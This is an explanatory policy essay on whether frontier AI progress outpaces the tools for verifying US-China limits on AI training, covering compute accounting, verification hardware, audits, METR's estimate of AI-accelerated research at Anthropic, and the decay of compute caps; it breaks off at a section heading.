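# Whether AI capabilities advance faster than the tools to verify AI agreements

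## Agreeing to limits on AI before compliance can be checked

Some proposals would have states accept limits on the most capable AI systems now and work out how to check compliance later. Suppose the United States and China each agreed not to train any AI model above a stated size. The limit would apply immediately, but neither government has a dependable way to tell what goes on inside the other's data centers, and one may be years away. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives expert estimates that start at two years and tens of millions of dollars for checks that work through the AI hardware itself, though the most pessimistic experts think such checks are impossible. Meanwhile, AI companies in both countries would keep improving their methods, and it is far from clear that the agreement would last until the checks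 were ready.

A *commit-now, verify-later* agreement binds the parties to limits on AI as soon as they sign it, before they have built the means to check compliance. *Verification* means the processes and tools one party uses to check that another follows agreed rules. The *verification gap* is the period in which a rule is in force but the tools to check it are not yet reliable. These rules apply to *frontier models*, AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

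One way to limit such models is to limit *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI. People measure it in chips, chip-hours or *FLOP* (floating-point operations, which are single elementary calculations). The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead an international coalition whose members would cap the size of training runs, measured in FLOP. They make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

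### What a verifier has to find out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a "prover" declares how it has used its large-scale compute. For an international agreement, the prover would be a government, answering for the companies on its territory. A "verifier", which could be another government or a third party, then tries to find out whether the declaration is true and complete. Large-scale means as much computation as thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months, which is about what it takes to develop a model near the frontier. Smaller jobs fall outside the scheme, partly because policing them could mean intruding on ordinary consumer hardware.

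For *declared* uses of compute, the verifier has to establish whether the models and their outputs were produced as the prover described, and whether the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as an acceptable result on a test for dangerous knowledge. Neither check is much use alone. A state could submit a harmless model for testing while running a different one, and the test results would be accurate but wouldn't apply to the model it was using.

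*Undeclared* uses pose a different problem because there is no statement to check against the facts. The verifier has to make sure that the declarations account for everything the chips in known data centers did, and that nobody has a hidden data center, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites, that could be used for a forbidden training run. Looking at the AI products that a country's companies offer to the public is not enough, because a secret model for cyberattacks or internal research would never appear among them.

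That makes four checks, and a prover that wants to cheat will go for the one most likely to miss it. Baker and colleagues infer that the overall chance of catching a violation equals the chance at the weakest check:

$$P(\text{caught}) = \min(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4)$$

where each *p* is the probability that one of the four checks exposes a violation aimed at it. To take invented numbers, suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times out of ten but a hidden data center only twice in ten. The agreement then offers a two-in-ten chance of detection, and better tests of declared models do nothing to raise it. Even this may flatter the verifier. As Baker and colleagues admit, the rule ignores a state that combines small violations, say some unreported work in known data centers plus a modest hidden site.

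Success at all four would still leave important work undone. A verifier might prove that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, but that limit might be the wrong one for keeping people safe. States also have to decide on penalties and impose them, because detection alone doesn't stop violations. An outright refusal to cooperate is easier to deal with than it sounds, because the parties can agree in advance to treat refusal as a breach.

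The tools for the job fall into three families.

*Compute accounting* means checking that a country's declared AI workloads add up to what its known chips could have done. If the declared projects explain only 70 percent of that work, the verifier can ask about the rest. Chips are suited to this kind of accounting because, unlike data and algorithms, they can't be copied at will, and because a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

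*Verification hardware* consists of features in AI chips, or devices attached to them, that record or constrain what the chips do. It might let a verifier learn what kind of work a chip did without exposing trade or state secrets. Baker and colleagues expect that people will still be able to circumvent such hardware until research and infrastructure are much more advanced.

A *model audit* is an outside examination of a model, its developer's practices, or both, against stated requirements. The auditor may conduct a single review or work as an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Audits cover only declared models, so even an auditor with flawless tests would learn nothing about an undeclared one.

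In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the field differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity", a milder assessment than the estimate of "impossible" from some of the experts the UN board canvassed.

### Why states might sign first

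The dangers that an AI agreement is meant to prevent may arrive before the tools to verify it, so building the tools before signing may be less cautious than it seems. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued ahead of the US-China talks of September 2026 that AI control needs time above all, and that economic and geopolitical pressure keeps time short. One particular fear is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, recently said this will require international cooperation. If the process takes hold within the next few years, states that wait for finished verification hardware could end up signing after someone has built the models they wanted to prevent.

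According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately *pacing* frontier AI development. Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Even then, rival states would want to know that the other side was also slowing down.

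Another reason to sign early is that political openings close. American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington, according to the Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. More than two years then passed without official talks, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given the pace of the technology. The most optimistic estimate for building verification hardware is also two years, so a government that started at the time of the Geneva talks and refused to sign until it had finished could easily have had no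 one left to negotiate with.

Opportunities to agree on limits can also arise suddenly. Baker and colleagues cite the September 11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis as shocks after which states, including rivals, cooperated deeply and fairly quickly. After a comparable shock from AI, governments would have to rely on whatever verification tools already existed. But Baker and colleagues also warn that even then, states might cooperate only if they could verify each other's compliance.

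Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a version of this sequence to the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), he suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Systems for governments to verify each other's commitments would come next, followed by a global alert system. A state with no plans for such weapons gives up nothing by renouncing them, whereas a cap on frontier training would require both signatories to give up something they badly want. The lack of checks matters more when obeying a rule requires a greater sacrifice.

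### The US-China talks up to December 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new government dialogue on AI. Expectations were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote shortly beforehand that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but had plenty to discuss.

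Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September, and a summit in Washington followed within days. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the summit's AI results: a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the plan in their own statements, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. On the morning of the talks, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that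 China took the same position.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing practices could one day help auditors agree on what to measure, but exchanging them does not oblige either country to run a test or share the results with the other.

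When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke notes that he gave no details. The Chinese account, carried in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on the subject, in which Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. According to the summary in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

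The closest thing to a rule came from Bessent the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if it were put into practice, it would not limit the training of frontier models.

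As of early December 2026, the United States and China have announced no limit on the training or capabilities of frontier AI, even one to be verified later. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the improvement in relations may not last. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips again, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count those curbs among the threats to the détente, along with an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington.

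### The argument that early commitments fail

A limit on frontier AI could still come out of these talks, or out of some later crisis, well before the tools to check it are ready. The case that it would fail has four premises:

1. AI capabilities advance quickly.
2. The tools for checking compliance mature slowly.
3. Restraint that a rival cannot check will not last, because one side will break it or abandon it.
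4. Nothing available now can bridge the gap until the tools work.

If all four premises hold, a limit that takes effect at signing will collapse, or hold back only the side that obeys it, before anyone can verify compliance. The next sections examine the premises in this order.

If verification tools are slow to develop, an agreement will go longer without reliable checks, and fast AI progress makes each month of that gap more dangerous. A three-year gap would be tolerable if the frontier models of 2029 were much like those of 2026, but fast progress could produce several generations of models in that time. The limit could also become outdated if developers learned to reach a given capability with less compute than the agreement allows.

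The claim that limits on AI won't last if they can't be checked is based on mistrust. A state that holds back alone may put itself at a strategic disadvantage. Baker and colleagues observe that for some dangers it would not even be safer, because it could face the same hazards from a careless rival's systems while having a weaker AI industry of its own. An agreement can fall apart even if nobody cheats, because it is enough for one government to suspect the other and have no way to check.

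Still, verification is a matter of degree, and much of it depends on timing. The *detection lag* is the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. *Breakout time* is the time a violator needs to gain a decisive or dangerous capability after starting to cheat. Suppose breakout takes six months. If the honest party needs ten months to discover the violation, it finds out too late. If it needs only two, it has four months left to protest or resume its own work, so even fairly crude checks may deter cheating. Fast AI progress also makes verification harder because it tends to shorten breakout time.

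Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work need no new technology, so they could help check compliance while better tools are developed. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as ready to implement, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that relied on a few loyal accomplices. States could also adopt an *interim restraint*, a temporary limit on development while they build verification. Or they could agree on a *tripwire*, an observable sign that triggers a set response such as a pause. The sign might be a result on a dangerous-capability test, or a certain value of a new model's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text before later training (lower is better). But a tripwire requires someone outside the company to be able to see the sign, and a developer that wants to keep going has a strong incentive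 to hide it.

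## How fast frontier AI is advancing

AI capabilities seem to advance quickly, but the speed is hard to measure. Researchers track progress through test scores, the length of the tasks a model can finish, indexes that combine many tests, and the share of AI research that AI now does. These measures can give quite different impressions of the same model.

### What "fast" can mean

Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, have risen very fast. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces its latest generation of models, reports 98 percent for the new model. It also reports 99.9 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests skill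 at exploiting security flaws. These scores have almost no room to rise, so they can't show whether the next model is slightly better or far better. Benchmarks can also make a model look more capable than it is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that many contain only problems that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, estimates how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's *time horizon*. Time horizons have grown exponentially, historically doubling about every seven months. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, suggests that the doubling time fell to about 3.5 months during 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and other "reasoning" models arrived.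 These models work through a problem at length before they answer.

The strongest models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Measuring models by how long their tasks take people is getting harder at that length, because timing experts on jobs that last weeks is slow and expensive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

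Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can translate these scores into effects on jobs or levels of danger. The index is more useful for comparing how many points a year the best models gain now with how many they gained before.

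The share of AI research done by AI probably matters most for the future pace, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, with figures for the second quarter. Thomas Kwa of METR used them to estimate how much more productive AI had made the company's researchers, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. Such estimates are difficult because writing code is only part of research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if code became instant and free, they could do at most twice as much research, however many more lines they produced.

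*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the pace inside a leading AI company is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it for eleven weeks, from mid-August to the end of October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding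 Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the data covered unreleased models and included staff surveys.

METR relies on donations and took no payment for the work, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies give it free access and tokens (the units companies use to measure model use). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

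The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For a model that Anthropic never released, the measurement uses the date when most employees gained access instead of a launch date.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure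 were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. This is a share of the increase in speed, not of all the research. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI help would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit, and without it Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but it thinks other causes probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Outsiders can't easily assess the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

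Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

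### What a doubling implies about research

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than a doubling of research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute, and the two growth rates add up:

$$g_{\text{capability}} = g_{\text{algorithms}} + g_{\text{compute}}$$

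Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means algorithmic progress must triple. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a factor of two to three.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so extra labor alone runs into diminishing returns. Cotra assumes a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally:

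$$\text{algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With experiment compute fixed, doubling progress takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which they now do faster. Cotra therefore estimates a speed-up of about ten times for each researcher, but calls the number very uncertain. Anthropic staff, asked informally, estimated about twelve times.

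If AI can already do that, better models might speed up research further, which would produce better models sooner. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks a doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute makes extra labor useless. The shortage could still slow progress later, when there are many AI workers but too few chips for their experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and building verification may take much longer than that.

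### Doubts about the acceleration

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. The best ECI scores across the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If this explanation is right, each company has sped up once, and the pace of the frontier as a whole has not doubled twice.

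Combined revenue growth can also speed up even when no single company is growing faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, shows combined revenue at frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in early 2026. Much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and now made up more of the total.

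Others ask whether AI progress jumped, sped up or both. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could once argue that progress made a single jump when Anthropic brought out its Mythos model and then continued at the same rate as before, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the line after it is also 1.63 times as steep as before.

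Planning around the exact figure of two would be a mistake, and the public evidence that AI caused most of the change is weaker than METR's confidence suggests.

The doubts matter less for the premise, because even by nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic is now moving about twice as fast as it was. The open question is whether it will speed up again.

### Google DeepMind's contrary figures

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

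The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different a few weeks later, when he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29 (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he did not claim the self-improvement process runs without people, and that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

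The October figures and the November remark may both be right. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra argues, a company could need more and more help from AI to keep its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in progress even though progress stayed on trend. Kavukcuoglu also gave no measured rate, and one can't be inferred from four releases in five weeks. More frequent releases can look like faster progress even when capabilities rise no faster, so Epoch AI adjusts for release frequency in one version of its trend analysis.

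I would be wrong, in any case, to treat METR's figure for Anthropic as the speed of the whole industry.

The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is a better guide to that. But an agreement has to work even for the fastest company it covers, since that company will probably reach a dangerous capability first.

### Uneven abilities and dangerous thresholds

AI models that score well on well-specified tasks don't necessarily do good office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research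 tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

These weaknesses are a reason for caution about METR's estimate, which concerns tasks with clear goals, unlike choosing a good research question. But the weaknesses may not last long. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round of Epoch's test, both at about 65 percent. Less than a month later, Anthropic's next version scored 17 points higher, while OpenAI's score stayed the same.

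For an agreement on AI limits, a model's average ability matters less than when particular dangerous abilities arrive. Governments would sign one to prevent specific dangers, such as a model that can carry out a major cyberattack by itself or help a novice make a biological weapon. These abilities can arrive well before general competence, so a government that waited for AI to become a competent all-round employee before worrying about cyberattacks would act too late. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got full marks on ExploitBench but about 65 percent on Epoch's office tasks.

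Uneven capabilities can also delay a danger. A biological attack involves many steps, and a model that fails at one of them may be of little use to the attacker. Average capability can therefore make a danger seem nearer or further away than it is, so negotiators would need a separate forecast for each capability they fear. They would also need to know what companies have built but not released. Anthropic's employees can use a new model before the public can, and some models are never released, so a dangerous capability may exist for some time before another government has any sign of it.

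### How much progress fits into the wait

Time horizons are the simplest measure to plan with because they have a doubling time. Dividing the length of a wait by the doubling time gives the number of doublings during that wait. The table uses the historical doubling time of seven months and then half that, 3.5 months, which is also what *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* suggests for the period since 2024.

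| Wait for verification | Doublings at the old pace (7 months) | Growth in task length | Doublings at twice the pace (3.5 months) | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 | 3 times | 3.4 | 11 times |
| 3 years | 5.1 | 35 times | 10.3 | about 1,250 times |
| 5 years | 8.6 | 380 times | 17.1 | about 145,000 times |

If a model can now finish a job that takes a person one working day, then at the faster pace its successors would handle jobs of about two working weeks after one year, and jobs that take one person about five years after three. After five years, the projection reaches several centuries of work, which suggests that the extrapolation means little that far out. Nobody can say whether the trend would last that long or what such a model would do.

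Nostalgebraist's analysis is a good reason not to halve the doubling time again in response to METR's findings at Anthropic, since Anthropic's speed-up may be the same one that OpenAI had earlier. Halving it would give nearly seven doublings in the first year. METR's estimate is also in index points, which don't convert neatly into task lengths. But recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. None of these figures accounts for the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which would weaken a compute limit even if frontier AI stopped advancing.

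Whether verification is ready in time can depend on how fast AI advances. Suppose a dangerous capability is four doublings away and verification hardware takes two years to develop, the most optimistic estimate among the experts the UN board consulted. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the capability arrives after 28 months, four months after the hardware is ready. At twice that pace, it arrives after 14 months, ten months before the hardware is ready.

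## Counting computing power, and why the count loses force

The second premise is that tools for checking compliance mature slowly. Compute accounting is a good first test of this, because inspectors could begin part of it almost immediately. The count is currently too rough to catch a medium-sized violation. Even a perfect count would become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each FLOP.

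### From chips to declared workloads

The accounting starts with finding the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a low-tech method in which international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately if both governments let the inspectors in. Servers around the world could also roughly locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies, since the reply time limits how far away it can be. But the *Summary* of that work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and fake its location.

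Outside estimates of computing power are no substitute for access. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) draws on power disclosures, financial filings and analysis of large data centers. Its 90 percent interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). That interval spans more than 900,000 H100-equivalents, even though OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its capacity over time.

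Next, the verifier works out how much computation the chips could have done. Electricity meters can show how many hours the chips were active, but not their *utilization*, the share of a chip's theoretical maximum that a job uses. Utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, according to Baker and colleagues. Training programs also tend to repeat calculations, because redoing one can be faster than fetching the stored result. If a declared run needs 10²⁵ unique operations but the chips perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ because of repeats, an honest state can look as if it is hiding another job.

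To get around this, the verifier could assume that the state ran its declared jobs about as efficiently as anyone could. If the state claims more chip-hours than an efficient developer would need, the excess counts as unexplained. The verifier could also use sensors to check whether the power draw fits the declared job, but nobody yet knows how to predict a job's power draw reliably.

The state then hands over a record of what it ran, which would be much messier than a list of big training runs. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research compute at three companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. At OpenAI, roughly half of all compute in 2025 went to serving users. The verifier must also check experiments and user traffic, because a state could disguise a forbidden run as either.

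### Re-running a sample

The verifier can check whether the record is true through *partial re-execution*, which means repeating a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. For a training run, the verifier starts from one snapshot of the model and checks that the declared training produces the next. For everyday use, it reruns some recorded prompts and checks that the declared model gives the recorded answers.

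Sampling works well against crude fraud. If a share *f* of the record is false and the verifier re-runs *n* randomly chosen segments, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 5 percent of the record is false, 60 samples have a 95 percent chance of including a false segment. But some forgeries need only a few false segments. If a state combined the records of two different runs and presented them as one, only the joins would be wrong. With one bad join in 10,000 segments, 60 samples would find it 0.6 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that take little computing power on every segment.

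A state could also submit "training" code that copies in a finished model, or pad its record with calculations it never ran. The best-developed defense against forged training is to require a verifiably random order for the training data, which defeats any trick that depends on a carefully arranged sequence. This doesn't work when a model produces its own training data during training, as often happens in *reinforcement learning*, where developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. This is a serious weakness because reinforcement learning now makes up a large part of frontier training.

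The two governments also need a computing cluster for the re-running that both trust not to leak, because neither will hand its models and code to the other. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues still list trusted clusters among the unsolved problems, along with tests for forged code and data and ways to predict how efficiently a job should run. Inspectors could count chips and meter chip-hours today, but turning those numbers into a trustworthy account of what the chips did still needs research.

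### The unexplained remainder

The last step is subtraction. Suppose inspectors have counted 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and monitored them for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. They estimate utilization at 40 percent. The inputs are illustrative. The chips could have done

$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.40 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

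If the state declares that much work and the re-runs confirm it, there is no gap in the count. But if its engineers actually reached 44 percent, a tenth more than estimated, the chips did about 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The state could then have hidden a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the 3.3 × 10²⁴ that Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives for DeepSeek-V3, a well-known Chinese model.

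Assuming an error of only a tenth may be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in its cost estimates. On the same 20,000 chips, the pretraining range alone gives totals from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference larger than GPT-4's entire estimated training run. Access to the code should help a verifier narrow this range, but the range has to become much narrower.

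If the verifier chooses a high estimate of efficiency to be safe, an honest state can come under suspicion. For example, if the verifier assumes 44 percent and the state's engineers achieved only 40 percent, about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP will appear to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest helping the engineers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with payment, since the help would transfer technology.

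The same percentage error can also hide more computing as data centers grow. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, so one run would use about 4 percent of the site's monthly capacity. Lee expects a sister site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, when one run would use less than half a percent of that site's capacity.

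### How fast a fixed limit decays

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP at signing takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{\,t}}$$

after *t* years. Unfortunately, nobody knows *r* at all precisely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts it between 2 and 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, offers a best guess of 10 with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and admits that the evidence is "pretty shoddy". One way of weighting the data in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* produces the number in the title. As recently as October 2026, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that estimates of efficiency progress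 still differed by an order of magnitude.

The table shows what happens to a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP on the day of signing.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 50 times | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ |

At signing, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take the 20,000 chips in the example about two weeks. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, 200 chips could reach the same capability in two weeks two years later.

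The decay also makes errors in the count more dangerous. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than anyone could hide in the example's remainder. If the computing power needed to match Grok 4 fell tenfold each year, it would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, which would fit within that remainder.

If an agreement held, the decay would probably be slower than this. Some of the measured gains come from *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. This helps the small model catch up with the larger one but not surpass it. Other gains may depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the progress it measures to two changes in how developers build and train models, both of which help large runs far more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better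 algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. If a cap kept runs from growing, developers would lose the gains that depend on larger runs.

Relying on this would be unwise. The finding is extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸. A hidden run near a treaty limit would also be far larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it would get much of the gain. And if the limit were below the size of existing models, those models could still be used as teachers.

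### Training across many small sites

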